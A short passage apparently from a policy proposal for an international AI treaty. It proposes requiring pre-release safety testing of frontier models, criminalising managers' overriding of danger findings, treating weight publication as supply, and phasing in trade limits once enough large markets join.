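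Case 2 needs another clause, under which each party could require developers to test their most capable models before supplying them on its territory, and make it an offence for managers to override a finding that a model is too dangerous to release. The party could fine the company without proving that the model caused deaths, and prosecutors could charge managers who acted recklessly. The clause would apply wherever the managers made their decision, because the company supplied the model in that country. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download should count as supplying it.

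The treaty could enter into force with a small group of states, but its trade limits would have little effect until several large markets had joined. Drafters could therefore have the criminal offences and data-centre rules take effect first, and delay the trade limits until members accounted for an agreed share of the world's spending on AI.
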